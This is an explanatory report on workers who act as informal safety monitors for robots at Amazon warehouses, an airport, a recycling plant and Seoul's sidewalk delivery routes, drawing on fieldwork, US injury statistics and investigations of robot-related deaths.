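# Workers as de facto safety monitors in mixed human-robot workplaces

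## What does it mean to be a robot's safety monitor?

Robots have taken over a good deal of routine work in warehouses, factories, airports and recycling plants, and many of them work close to people. When a robot jams, drops something or stops, a worker nearby usually fixes the problem. The same worker is often the first to notice a hazard around the robot. Some employers have made this a job with a title and training, while elsewhere it falls to whoever is closest. This is a matter of occupational safety, but it also bears on the broader question of what a person who is supposed to oversee a machine can really do.

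One type of Amazon warehouse shows how the work is divided. In *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers*, Stinson (2019) studied it from inside Amazon Robotics, the subsidiary that builds the company's warehouse robots. Thousands of robots drive under tall shelving units called pods, lift them and carry them to stations around the edge of the floor, where workers take out the products customers have ordered. Thin, flexible bands hold the products in place, but products often slip out while a pod is moving. A robot could run over a fallen bottle, for example, and stall.

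Workers monitoring the floor first learn of a problem from the robots, whose cameras detect objects in the way. Software marks the position of each object, and of any disabled robot, on a tablet application the workers carry. The application shows only what a camera has detected, and a person at floor level can see little beyond the first few feet. If a bottle bursts where no robot has detected it, the spill can go unnoticed for quite some time while the robots' wheels spread it, until several robots fail.

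A floor monitor then closes a strip of grid squares, or cells, to keep robots out, and walks in to fetch the bottle or recover the robot. Closing a path to the middle of the floor can block more of it than the bottle did. Amazon's rule of thumb was to start with problems that cut off a station or had waited longest, but the monitors Stinson shadowed mostly chose the nearest problem because the walk to the far side takes so long. Two monitors who entered from opposite sides could accidentally cut the floor in half with their closed cells and trap robots on both sides.

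Afterwards, someone has to reopen the closed cells. Only the monitor has seen the floor. Managers judge the floor's performance by throughput and by idle time, when workers at the stations have nothing to pick, and closed cells can worsen both. The building's rules and habits determine whether a monitor can keep the cells closed for another ten minutes to mop up properly when a supervisor wants the robots moving.

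Amazon also gives some workers a vest that signals their position to the robots. Amazon quotes Gregory Moss, one of 25 to 30 people per shift who wear the vest at a California warehouse, on how it works. He switches on an access path and walks out to retrieve a fallen item, and robots that come too close stop. Brad Porter, then a vice president of Amazon Robotics, explained in Retail Gazette that workers previously had to mark out the cells by hand. The vest makes the walk safer but does not help find spills.

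The stalled robot is an example of an *exception*, an event that a robot cannot handle alone, such as a jam, a dropped item, a stall or a blocked path. Dealing with one is called *exception handling*. Exceptions matter for safety because they bring people into areas where otherwise only robots operate. Most accidents between people and robots happen in "non-routine operating conditions", according to the US Department of Labor, as reported in The Week's *Amazon creates ‘anti-robot vests’ to protect workers from droid collisions*.

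A *de facto safety monitor* is a worker whom others rely on to notice and deal with a robot's hazards, although nobody has formally given that worker the job. Amazon's floor monitors are a borderline case. Amazon lists "robotic floor monitors" among its new job categories, but the "floor health" that Stinson's monitors looked after is largely a matter of keeping products flowing, and the safety part of a formal floor-clearing job can remain informal. A clearer example is a picker at a station who happens to see a bottle drop from a pod, because warning a colleague isn't part of the picker's formal job and takes time away from picking.

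The worker responsible for noticing a hazard may not be the one exposed to it or the one with authority to stop the machine. In December 2018, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey ran over a stray can of bear repellent and burst it, and The Week reported that 24 workers went to hospital. They were not all responsible for spotting the can. Noticing hazards is also hard because people are poor at watching for rare faults, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983.

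*Stop authority* is the recognised power to halt a machine or a task without asking permission first or being punished afterwards. Having a stop button does not by itself give a worker this authority. If workers may press the button but have to account for the lost minutes at the end of the shift, their authority to use it is doubtful.

### Where people stand while the robot runs

The reader will meet four kinds of robot, and they differ most in how close people are during normal running.

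A *caged arm* is the traditional industrial robot, which welds, lifts or packs inside a fenced cell. While it runs, people outside the fence feed it parts and watch for trouble. The fence stops protecting them when they go in to clear a jam or do maintenance. *Robotics*, a hazard guidance page from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes a 1984 case in which a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. Lockout/tagout rules, which require cutting and locking a machine's energy supply before anyone works inside it, are meant to protect people during this work.

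A *collaborative arm* works without a safety cage, at a bench or on a line, in a space that people share while it moves, so they are within its reach all day. Their remaining work is to hand it parts, correct what it misplaces, and keep their hands and heads out of its way. Engineers often call such an arm a cobot, but safety standards refer to collaborative *applications* because safety depends on how the arm is used. An arm that is harmless with a plastic cap in its gripper can be dangerous with a blade. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from the federal institute that researches occupational safety, uses "collaborative robots" more broadly, to include mobile robots and powered exoskeletons. Among the risks of robots that work close to people, NIOSH lists unexpected contact, distraction from other hazards, and mental stress, such as from distrust of what the robot can do.

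*Goods-to-person robots*, the kind in the Amazon scene, bring shelves to a worker who stays at a station. They usually run in a fenced area, guided by markers on the floor. During normal operation, workers at the stations pick or stow whatever arrives, and they are further from the moving machines than someone beside a collaborative arm. The few workers allowed inside the fenced area handle any problems there.

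*Free-roaming mobile robots* carry goods or clean floors in the same aisles and corridors where people stand, walk and push carts. Amazon's Proteus, for example, navigates on its own and detects obstacles, so it can work outside fenced areas. Between their own tasks, workers keep the robots' routes clear and free robots that get stuck. Without a fence, there is no definite point of entry where an employer can install a lock or require a vest or training, so anyone on the floor can become the monitor.

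Safety research began earlier for caged robots than for other kinds. NIOSH studied robots extensively in the 1980s, but only those designed to operate in isolation from workers. In September 2017, it founded a centre that also covers collaborative and mobile robots.

All of these machines are spreading. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, almost 38,500 of them in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That count covers arms, caged or not, but excludes mobile robots, which the federation classes as service robots. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of service robots for transport and logistics at 117,500, up 21 percent from the year before. These figures don't include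 the number of people who work beside the machines or look after them.

### How the United States counts injuries

Most of the numbers on robots and injuries come from American records, and they are hard to interpret without knowing which cases are counted. OSHA requires employers to log work-related injuries and illnesses. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that a case is *recordable* if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work, a transfer to another job, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Certain significant injuries also count once a doctor has diagnosed them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every year and estimates national figures from their logs.

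A *days-away case* keeps the worker off work. In a *restricted-duty case*, the worker stays on the job but does lighter tasks or moves to another post. Private employers reported 2.4 million recordable cases for 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). Of these, 842,500 involved days away, 558,300 involved restriction or transfer, and about a million involved neither. The category depends partly on the employer, because the same sprained wrist may count as a restricted-duty case instead of a days-away case if a manager finds desk work for the injured picker.

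To compare workplaces of different sizes, statisticians use a rate per 100 full-time workers:

rate = cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a company had 11 recordable cases in 130,000 hours, so its rate was 11 × 200,000 / 130,000, or 16.9. Five of the cases involved days away from work, for a days-away rate of 7.7. For all of private industry in 2025, the recordable rate was 2.3 and the days-away rate was 0.8. Warehousing and storage had 4.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers.

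Such a rate covers everyone in the building, so it can change very little even when monitors are injured much more often. Imagine a warehouse with 1,000 full-time workers and 44 injuries a year, the industry average. If 50 of those workers handle the robots' exceptions and their injury rate doubles, the warehouse has about two more injuries a year, and its rate rises from 4.4 to 4.6 per 100 workers. The rate for the whole warehousing industry fell by as much between 2024 and 2025. The type of injury doesn't help much either. A monitor who strains their back reaching for a bottle on the robot floor would most likely be counted under overexertion, the most common cause of injury in general warehousing, along with people who have never been near a robot.

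The log also depends on workers reporting their injuries. In a GAO survey of 62 warehouse workers, some gave reasons for not telling their employer about an injury. Advocacy groups recruited most of the respondents, and 77 percent worked for one company, so the survey cannot show how common this is.

OSHA also publishes *Severe Injury Reports*. Employers must tell the agency within 24 hours when a work injury leads to in-patient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and OSHA publishes these cases with a short description of what happened. Researchers can search the descriptions for robots, which they cannot do with the rates. But the reports do not include hours worked, so they cannot be used to calculate rates, and they leave out the states that run their own safety agencies under OSHA's approval (21 of them for private workplaces, by GAO's count).

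These sources use "serious" and "severe" differently. In OSHA's reporting rules, a severe injury is one of the three kinds just listed, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its example, calls days-away cases "more serious". GAO reports 3.8 "serious" injuries and illnesses per 100 workers in transportation and warehousing in 2022, far too many to be hospitalisations and amputations alone. A warehouse could therefore have a high rate of serious injuries in GAO's sense and no severe injuries in OSHA's.

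Injury figures can help show whether work beside robots hurts people more or less than the work it replaced, and what happens to the workers who deal with the exceptions. Goods-to-person robots spare pickers miles of walking, but they also create a floor that somebody has to enter. Injury logs do not record whether the workers who keep a robot running safely gain any say over how they work, or whether they can stop the machine when they think they should. Evidence on those questions of authority has to come from job surveys, fieldwork and the law.

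## What do workers do when a robot fails?

The fullest account of workers as de facto safety monitors is *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022), a 20-month study of four cleaning robots and the people around them at an airport in the US Rust Belt, from June 2020 to February 2022. The airport began using the robots in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They drive themselves along a mapped route, scrub the floor and disinfect it with ultraviolet light. The manufacturer supplied them free, and in return used the airport to test early versions of its software and hardware add-ons. All names from the study are pseudonyms, including the manufacturer's, "Northfield Robotics".

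The airport's cleaners work for a facilities contractor, and each makes four rounds of an assigned route in an eight-hour shift. Early in the pandemic only about ten of the 79 cleaners were still working, and staffing had not fully recovered by the end of the study. The cleaners said they had each taken on two or three extra tasks, some to cover for absent colleagues and some because of the robots. A fully staffed team might have complained less about the same robots.

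At first the researchers mainly shadowed managers and interviewed administrators and engineers, then realised this left out the people who dealt with the robots directly. They held two half-hour workshops with sixteen cleaners in all, in a storage room away from the managers' offices, using drawings of typical scenes to prompt discussion. They also followed two staff members for four and a half hours each. The evidence about the cleaners' experience therefore comes from the workshops, these ride-alongs (some of them with a shift manager) and informal conversations during site visits.

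### Spills, jerks and radio calls

The cleaners reported seeing the robots fail every day. A robot might stop suddenly because a traveller had walked too close or because a new sign stood in its mapped path, and then stay where it was. A sudden stop could spill water from the tank, and a cleaner called Barbara said "it's not little dribbles". Her colleague Margaret said that when people passed on both sides, a robot would start jerking back and forth, and it sometimes continued after they had gone.

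The robots could also leave water on the floor while moving. In *AI and Essential Labor* (Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), an article from the same research project, a maintenance supervisor explained that the navigation software made the robots turn more than seemed necessary. Each turn loosened the squeegee that wipes up behind the robot, and a loose squeegee leaves a wet trail.

The contractor and the county authority that runs the airport both treat passengers' slips and falls as a primary concern because an accident can lead to a lawsuit. Preventing falls was a core part of the cleaners' job before the robots came, so when a robot stalled and spilled, a nearby cleaner could hardly ignore the hazard, regardless of who was officially responsible for the robots.

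A cleaner who found a faulty robot had to radio a shift manager. Managers also called cleaners away without warning to mop up after a robot elsewhere in the building. In a workshop, a cleaner called Aggie said it was unrealistic to expect people to drop what they were doing and go. At a morning briefing, one of the staff shouted, "I'm not wearing roller skates", and another complained that the robots added ten minutes to the routine. While doing other work, staff also had to play a "guessing game" about where the robots were and whether they were still running, which annoyed them at least as much as the extra ten minutes.

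Some workers reduced the failures by emptying a robot's water tank and removing its scrubbers, so it could keep moving around the airport with only its ultraviolet light working. This stopped the spills, but the robot no longer cleaned the floor.

The cleaners had also begun to watch the robots for passengers' safety, though nobody had asked them to prevent accidents. In one workshop they listed near misses they had seen. A passenger had stopped suddenly to check a phone, and an oncoming robot narrowly missed them. Other passengers jumped in front of the robots to test them or tried to ride them. Aggie expected to see a robot fall down the escalator one day. Kang and Fox describe no injuries and give no total for the near misses, so their evidence doesn't show how dangerous the robots were.

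### Who knew how to fix the robots

Scott had been a cleaner at the airport for about five years and had watched the manufacturer demonstrate the robots. He took one of the researchers aside to say he wanted proper training. He thought it would save him from radioing a manager at every fault, and he couldn't see why the cleaners hadn't had the chance to be trained.

Only one or two shift managers had received dedicated training, and they had plenty of other work. Antoni, a senior shift manager with a background in mechanical engineering, had the most training. The airport's administrators had given him a checklist of fourteen robot maintenance tasks. He grew agitated as he went through it with the researchers and circled five tasks he had never been trained to do, saying, "I don't know what these things are."

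Antoni was also supposed to decide how to train everyone else. The contractor usually has workers sign up for new responsibilities and gives priority to the most senior. He doubted that this would pick the people best able to look after a robot. His objection is reasonable, but as a result, the cleaners who were first to encounter faults had no formal preparation for them.

Antoni and another shift manager, Tegan, showed the researchers four places where robots had strayed from their usual routes:

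- A robot had repeatedly torn up the corners of some rubber mats.
- One had come within inches of entering a shop while the sales assistant was serving a customer. The assistant confirmed this.
- One had run into a concession stand.
- One had narrowly missed the bar stools of a restaurant.

The two managers believed that all four incidents came right after the manufacturer had updated the software remotely. The evidence for this is weak, because Antoni said he was often unsure when an update had taken place, and the researchers did not compare the incidents with the manufacturer's records. His uncertainty is also a safety problem. He said he did not need to know what was in an update, only how the robots' routes and behaviour might change. Without that information, the staff could not tell when to be more careful.

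Antoni was also poorly informed about repairs. A technician from the manufacturer received fault notices directly from the robots and fixed some problems remotely, but his visits tended to fall on Antoni's days off. So Antoni parked a broken robot in a corner of the storage closet and laid an unused scrubber over the faulty part. If the scrubber had moved when he came back, he assumed somebody had looked at the robot.

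Four cleaners suggested an app that would let them send a robot to a spill instead of leaving it on its fixed course. Failing that, they wanted the airport to give one person the sole job of tracking and maintaining the robots, which they had at first assumed the technician would do. However, Spektor and colleagues reported in 2021 that a dedicated staff member at their airport site followed the robots all day, restarting them and mopping up. Neither publication explains the difference. The arrangement may have changed, or one person may not have been enough to spare the others this work.

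### How the administrators saw it

The people in charge gave a very different account. The lead manager and an airport administrator said the robots "augmented" the existing cleaning, because the night shift polished the floors and the robots maintained them during the day. The manufacturer intended a robot to fit into an employee's routine and reduce their workload. The technician thought that getting people used to the equipment was the hardest part, and that running robots improved the cleaners' career prospects. One administrator attributed the staff's worries to ordinary nervousness about new technology and expected them to pass.

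Two findings count against that last explanation. Complaints persisted and doubts were growing as the pilot neared its second anniversary. Many of the complaints were also specific, and one central complaint was supported by the fact that the manufacturer had developed the robots for places with little foot traffic. Two shift managers said the airport's administrators decided to run the robots during the day and kept doing so as passengers returned. Cleaners suspected that this was "just for show". The marketing team's account is fairly close to that, since one of the team's aims was to signal to passengers that it was safe to travel.

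The technician has a point about fault reporting, since the robots sent their own alerts and the manufacturer did not depend on cleaners to notice a breakdown. Cleaners were still needed for other tasks, such as drying the floor and steering passengers around a stalled machine.

### The recycling plant

The airport was one of two sites in a larger project. *Patchwork* (2023), a paper from that project, calls this kind of work "patchwork", the human labour that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it actually does. The researchers saw workers constantly calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines.

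The other site was a recycling plant in the American South, where caged robot arms use cameras and machine learning to recognise valuable plastics on a conveyor, such as milk jugs, and pick them out with suction. A sorter stands beside the cage at nearly all times to collect what the arm drops or misses, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them*, which describes fieldwork by two of the researchers, Samantha Shorey and Dominique Montiel Valle. Montiel Valle visited the plant weekly and talked, mostly in Spanish, with the sorters, almost all of whom were Latina women.

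The sorters had worked out a routine of checking the two robots every ten minutes. They had also made their own tools for freeing rubbish from gaps in the machinery, where it can build up and break a conveyor belt. None of this was in a training manual. While doing their own sorting, they watched the robots and told supervisors or the repair team when something went wrong. Shorey said their pay had not changed.

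Some workers clean the stream of waste before it reaches the robots, and others remove what the machines have put in the wrong place. The plant's general manager told Spektor and colleagues that "sorters" was the wrong word and that these workers were closer to quality control staff. On average, the plant ran one extra day a month to make up for time lost to machine problems, though that figure covers all the machinery and not just the two robots.

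At the plant, unlike at the airport, a cage separates the sorters from the arm, and much of their monitoring therefore protects the output and the conveyors. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) describes how they sort by hand when an arm jams so that the whole system doesn't have to shut down. This also means that the jam affects managers less.

The same article points out that technology designers tend to describe such work as transitional, while the problems that cause it persist. *Minding the Stop-Gap*, a research paper that draws on observations at several robot sites, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls this work "stop-gap" labour and warns that dealing with a robot's unexpected errors can make workers less efficient than before. An employer that expects the extra work to vanish with the next software release has little reason to train or pay anyone for it. At the airport,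 this expectation had lasted almost two years.

### Exception handling as a job at Amazon

Amazon employs people, such as its floor monitors, to handle exceptions. At its Staten Island warehouse, the people who do this work are called the "amnesty team", according to the North Bay Business Journal's *Inside an Amazon warehouse, robots' ways rub off on humans*. Like the floor monitors, they wear a signalling vest inside the caged robot area.

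Amanda Taillon did this work in Connecticut, with a belt that served the same purpose. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that she found it "a little nerve-racking at first" to hear the robots moving without being able to see them, but had since got used to it.

Taillon has several advantages over the airport's cleaners. Clearing the floor is her job, so a fallen toy does not pull her away from other duties, and she has equipment that acts on the robots directly. A fence surrounds the robots, so she has no passengers to protect. But formal training may not be enough. Beth Gutelius, a researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago who has interviewed warehouse operators around the country, told O'Brien that workers are trained to work safely with robots, but that high productivity standards make the training hard to follow.

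Workers whose job title is to clear jams may not be trained to do it. Truthdig's *Warehouse Diaries* describes a freelance journalist's season as a "jam breaker" at an automated Amazon sorting centre near Pittsburgh. The training was two half-shifts of corporate videos, none of which explained the job. On the second night, the journalist stood alone on a platform above the floor, watching boxes go by on a conveyor. When boxes came too close together, the belt reversed and dropped them into a bin. After an hour, the journalist began putting them back out of boredom.

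Two hours into the shift the belt stopped altogether. The writer did not know how to restart it and waited quietly, partly to avoid being given something else to do. The jam spread up the line until even the people unloading the truck had to stop. After more than 15 minutes, a young supervisor pointed out the two buttons to press, RESET and START. The employer had assigned the writer to monitor the equipment without explaining what to look for. This is one person's account, and the equipment was a conveyor and sorter, not a mobile robot, but it shows how an employee paid to watch a machine can be unable to do anything when it stops.

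Amazon now reports operating more than a million robots, and at least one newer model is designed to hand work over to people. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the company's touch-sensing picking robot prompts workers to take over items it cannot handle. Planned handovers are easier to staff than unexpected problems such as a bottle on the floor, because the designers know where they will occur.

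Little independent fieldwork has been done in warehouses. In *From Implementation to Acceptance*, Bosch, Caris and colleagues interviewed 20 workers at two warehouses run by a logistics company headquartered in Belgium. Workers at one site had tested self-driving pallet carriers, while those at the other had only heard a presentation about them. The first results suggest that a bad test phase can make workers sceptical or turn them against the robots completely. Neither site had put the robots into regular use, so the interviews cannot show how workers handle exceptions day to day.

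### Delivery robots in Seoul

Sidewalk delivery robots in Seoul have official attendants whom the public is not supposed to notice. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two districts where the robots had been running for at least 18 months with state support. They walked alongside the robots, interviewed field operators and people at 15 participating businesses, and spoke with more than 30 others who shared the streets with the robots.

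The field operators drive the robots by hand to their waiting spots each morning, then follow them on deliveries, wearing casual clothes and carrying a phone and a controller. They adjust the route or speed and fix technical failures. When a customer comes to collect an order, the operator hides in a nearby building and steps out only if the customer gets stuck. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". These operators are probably the best-equipped monitors in any of the studies, but a pedestrian who wanted a robot to stop would not know whom to ask.

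Shop staff took over some of the courier's work. A human courier comes in, takes the order and finds room for an awkward package. With a robot, someone from the shop has to go outside and load it, call a second one if the order doesn't fit, and confirm everything in a separate app. If the staff are slow to respond, the app keeps alerting them and the platform phones. One worker, alone at the counter, said they couldn't keep up. These tasks aren't safety work in a strict sense, but they take up the attention of people who may also have to deal with a robot stuck outside the door.

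Couriers, sanitation workers and building managers had learned how the robots behaved without any training. A cargo driver knew that two robots came by at lunchtime and moved his cart aside for them. If a parked bicycle blocked a robot's way, the robot would wait until someone moved the bicycle. One building security guard had worked out that the robots couldn't see to the side, so the risk was at corners. The cleaners and recycling sorters had built up similar knowledge, and workers in all three places learned by being near the machines every day.

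### Six kinds of monitoring work

The fieldwork suggests that workers do six kinds of monitoring work. *Watching* means looking out for faults or hazards. *Clearing* means removing whatever blocks the robot, such as a fallen item, a jam or a cart. *Restarting* means getting a stopped machine going again, which can take anything from pressing a button to making a repair. *Cleaning up* means dealing with what the robot leaves behind, such as water or missed plastics. *Protecting bystanders* means keeping other people from harm, and *reporting* means telling someone who can act.

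| Work | Part of a dedicated job for | Added to the job of | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Seoul's field operators; Amazon's jam breakers | Recycling sorters; airport cleaners | Videos for the jam breaker; nothing in the sorters' manual |
| Clearing | Amazon's amnesty teams | Seoul's couriers and shopkeepers | Safety training at Amazon; none for people on the street |
| Restarting | Seoul's field operators; the airport robots' technician | Airport shift managers | One or two shift managers, with gaps |
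| Cleaning up | The airport's robot follower, in the 2021 account | Airport cleaners; recycling sorters | Ordinary cleaning and sorting skills |
| Protecting bystanders | None of the jobs described | Airport cleaners | None described |
| Reporting | Seoul's field operators | Airport cleaners; recycling sorters; Seoul shop staff | Informal |

One wet floor at the airport could involve all six. A cleaner would notice the robot, radio a manager, keep passengers away and mop up, but the manager or the technician would usually have to get the robot going. How long it stood in the way depended on how soon one of them was free. The division of work at Amazon is simpler, because an amnesty worker can fetch the item and let the robots move again in one trip.

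Robotics researchers have proposed a broader scheme. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 research papers that use "wrangler" for a person who looks after a robot. Its categories include maintaining, protecting, intervening, troubleshooting, tidying and explaining the robot to other people. The six kinds above leave out explaining because it came up so little at the workplaces, though a cleaner who warns a passenger about a jerking robot is doing a bit of it. In an early laboratory, a wrangler was someone who held a robot on a rope for safety. Twelve of the 36 papers describe wranglers protecting the robot or the people near it, a job no one had at the airport.

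Only two of the 36 papers describe people who took on the role without being assigned it. This low number reflects what researchers record more than how common such workers are. In many of the papers the wranglers were members of the research team, and the authors suspect that the work often goes under other names. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2026) similarly writes of collaborative robots that people who help bridge the gap naturally emerge in many organisations, and that their contributions get far less attention than the technology.

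Employers keep records of robot operations, but these mostly leave out the help people give. The airport's administrators and the county authority received daily activity data. In Seoul, field operators photographed the robots' dashboards after deliveries to document the distance travelled, and the delivery platforms logged how long shops took to prepare orders and respond. Neither Kang and Fox nor Cheon and Shin describe a log of how often or for how long people had to step in.

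Because of this gap, a cleaner who wants the airport to pay for a dedicated robot minder has to argue from memory, while the administrator has daily figures on what the robots did. But better records could also hurt workers. Spektor and colleagues warned that the airport robots' movement data could be used to monitor individual cleaners, and they recommended that employers set privacy rules before collecting any of it.

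### When the work is lighter or more skilled

Some workers prefer exception handling to the work it replaced. The Truthdig writer had also worked at an older Amazon sorting centre nearby, where people unloaded, scanned and stacked packages by hand and software flagged anyone who stood idle for more than a few minutes. Work at the automated centre was physically easier and far less pressured. A supervisor told the writer that "your time is your own", and most of a shift consisted of waiting and looking at a phone. A logistics consultant estimates that the automated centre handles about 80 percent more packages with 482 workers than the older one did with 700, or roughly 2.6 times as many packages per worker.

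The writer found the job tedious and thought it taught nothing. The recycling sorters' work was also repetitive, but they knew the machines' quirks better than outsiders would have guessed, and Montiel Valle found that they felt fulfilled and proud of what they did. They objected that executives visited monthly to admire the machines but did not give the women's work the same recognition. Scott's request for training at the airport also suggests that workers can value this work, since he was asking to do more of the repairs himself, on better terms.

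Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, has argued that robots shift people towards problem-solving and common sense. While he was talking to the reporter O'Brien, a robotic arm that stacked crates let them topple over. An employee switched it off, found a weakness in the pallet, rearranged the crates and restarted the arm. The employee handled the failure skilfully and evidently felt free to stop the machine, but it is hard to say how typical this was because a senior executive and a reporter were watching.

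In Seoul, motorcycle couriers did not see the robots as competitors, and people who met the robots every day often called them *giteukhada*, Korean for roughly "admirable", which adults tend to say of a child who has done an errand well. Some shop owners were glad to have fewer tensions with human couriers, and several valued the publicity. Owners could also switch off robot orders during the lunch rush. The airport's cleaners could not similarly keep robots away during the busiest hours, which may partly explain the difference in mood.

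Low pay and low status do not fully explain why so much of this work goes unnoticed. In Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory reports that engineers regularly spent days repairing a humanoid robot and did not think the repairs worth mentioning to outsiders. But repair was part of the engineers' job, and they had tools and knowledge for it that the airport's cleaners lacked.

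Exception handling varies in how difficult and how absorbing it is. In the better cases, the worker knows how to fix faults and either has time set aside for the robots or can turn them away when busy. The fieldwork covers too few places to show whether robots usually give workers more say over their jobs, so answering that would take large surveys.

### How often do people have to step in?

The fieldwork can't establish how often the robots failed or how they affected slips, interruptions and workload. The cleaners said they saw failures every day, but no one counted them or compared them with the hours the robots ran. The researchers also did not measure slips, interruptions or workload before the robots arrived, and they had no similar airport without robots for comparison. That sort of evidence would have to come from injury records.

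The choice of sites also affects how common failures appear. The airport had free robots that the manufacturer was still testing there, during a pandemic and with a depleted staff. The Seoul robots ran in official test districts under exemptions from ordinary rules. Both sites probably had more failures than a settled operation would, or at least more people standing by to deal with them. Kang and Fox also set out to bring forward stories that administrators' accounts had left out. That was sensible, but it makes their paper a better guide to what can go wrong than to an average day. The Staten Island report may instead understate failures, because the reporter had a press chaperone and Amazon had offered the visit to answer a former worker's criticisms.

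Companies that have put humanoid robots into factories report shifts of up to ten hours but have not disclosed how often people had to intervene, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. The newest robots may well need less help, but shift length alone doesn't show this. A robot that needs rescuing every half hour can still complete a ten-hour shift, but it needs a person assigned to it, unlike a robot that needs rescuing once a week. Cheon and Shin suggest that regulators could require operators to publish their intervention rates and the working conditions of the people who intervene.

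## How do robots injure the people who attend to them?

The airport's cleaners told Kang and Fox about near misses but not injuries. Researchers have studied how robots hurt people by using investigations of single deaths and searching official injury records for mentions of robots. Where these sources record the task, the victim had often approached a robot because something was wrong with it.

### A forklift that restarted by itself

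In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in Washington State. The Washington State FACE Program, which investigates workplace deaths, reconstructed the accident in *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018).

The plant's forklifts steered themselves with lasers and reflectors. When a sensor detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the object, then resumed its task. The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing the object, which would keep the forklift still until somebody reset it by hand. If workers skipped that step, the forklift would start again once the object was gone.

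Strips of plastic wrapping tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and got in front of the sensors. Employees said that these "stringers" frequently set off the alarms.

An alarm sounded while the coordinator was working in the warehouse. Shortly afterwards another worker heard noises over the radio, looked in and saw him slumped over a forklift. When the forklift began to move again, the other worker hurried over and pressed the emergency stop. Investigators had to infer how the accident began, and they believe the coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic, in a spot the sensors did not cover. When the plastic came free, the forklift resumed its work and lowered the forks onto him.

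Pulling out the plastic therefore restarted the machine. Most workers who skipped the emergency stop would probably have come to no harm, because a forklift drives off if nobody is under the forks, and frequent alarms would have given them many chances to learn this. The forklift carried signs warning people not to stand under the forks. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, summarises the investigators' recommendations, which focus on training, spot checks and adding the manufacturer's requirements to the company's written procedures. Another remedy would be a forklift that stays still after every stop until somebody resets it. This would protect a worker who forgets the emergency stop, but someone would have to reset the forklift for every strip of plastic.

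### The only person who knew the code

A 46-year-old foreman in Michigan died inside a robot's cell while attending to its sensors, according to Michigan State University's *Case 135*. The robot took parts out of a press and put them on a conveyor, and the sensors signalled when a part was ready.

The cell's gate had a two-key lock. To open it, a worker had to take a key from the control panel, which switched the robot to manual mode, and turn that key at the gate. The lock was faulty, so the gate could open without the key from the panel. Instead of using the gate, the foreman walked in at the end of the control panel, where there was no barrier, while the robot was in automatic mode. He had not locked out the robot or taken its teach pendant, the handheld controller for moving a robot manually. After he cleaned the sensors and handled a connector, the arm moved forward, hit him in the back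 and pinned him between the two halves of the press.

His colleagues could not back the robot off because the pendant needed a code that nobody else on the shift knew. They switched the robot to manual mode and waited for someone from another shift. State inspectors cited the employer for having no gate that would stop the robot when opened, no written lockout procedure for minor servicing and no training for the employees who did it. The employer also kept no injury log, so a less serious accident at the same press might never have been counted in the national figures.

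In two other Michigan deaths, the victim's formal job was to attend to the robots. Michigan State University's *Case 318* describes a robot weld technician on a car-parts line that stopped often, sounding an alarm each time. He apparently entered through a gate that should have shut the robots down, but he did not put his own lock on the gate's key. A transfer robot pinned him against a rack, and colleagues found the gate closed and the line in automatic mode. Inspectors had previously cited the company for similar lockout failures.

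In Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a maintenance technician went into a welding cell to work on a robot that reached in from the next cell. She had that robot's controller with her. A robot from the cell on the other side, which she had not locked out, then brought in a part and crushed her head.

Of the four victims, the dock coordinator comes closest to being a de facto safety monitor. Two others were technicians by job title, so informal status cannot fully explain the injuries. In all four cases, a robot could still move while someone was within its reach.

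Lockout would prevent many such deaths, but it can get in the way of repairs. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, a safety specialist named Taubitz estimates that about 95 percent of maintenance tasks after a breakdown need the power on at some point. He compares this to a mechanic running an engine with the hood open to find the fault. His figure is a guess, but it helps explain why employers rely so heavily on workers' judgment about when to shut a machine down fully.

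### Forty-one deaths

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023), a NIOSH researcher, looked for all such deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which combines death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government records. The census had no code for robots, so he searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to check that a robot was involved.

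One study found 41 robot-related deaths. In 32 of them, or 78 percent, the robot hit or caught the victim while moving under its own power. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary and seven were mobile.

Twenty-four of the 41 descriptions (59 percent) mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of those specified the kind, and in 12 the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are all ways of handling an exception, so at least 29 percent of the victims died while handling one. The true share is probably higher, because seven of the maintenance cases had no further detail and many early descriptions were very short.

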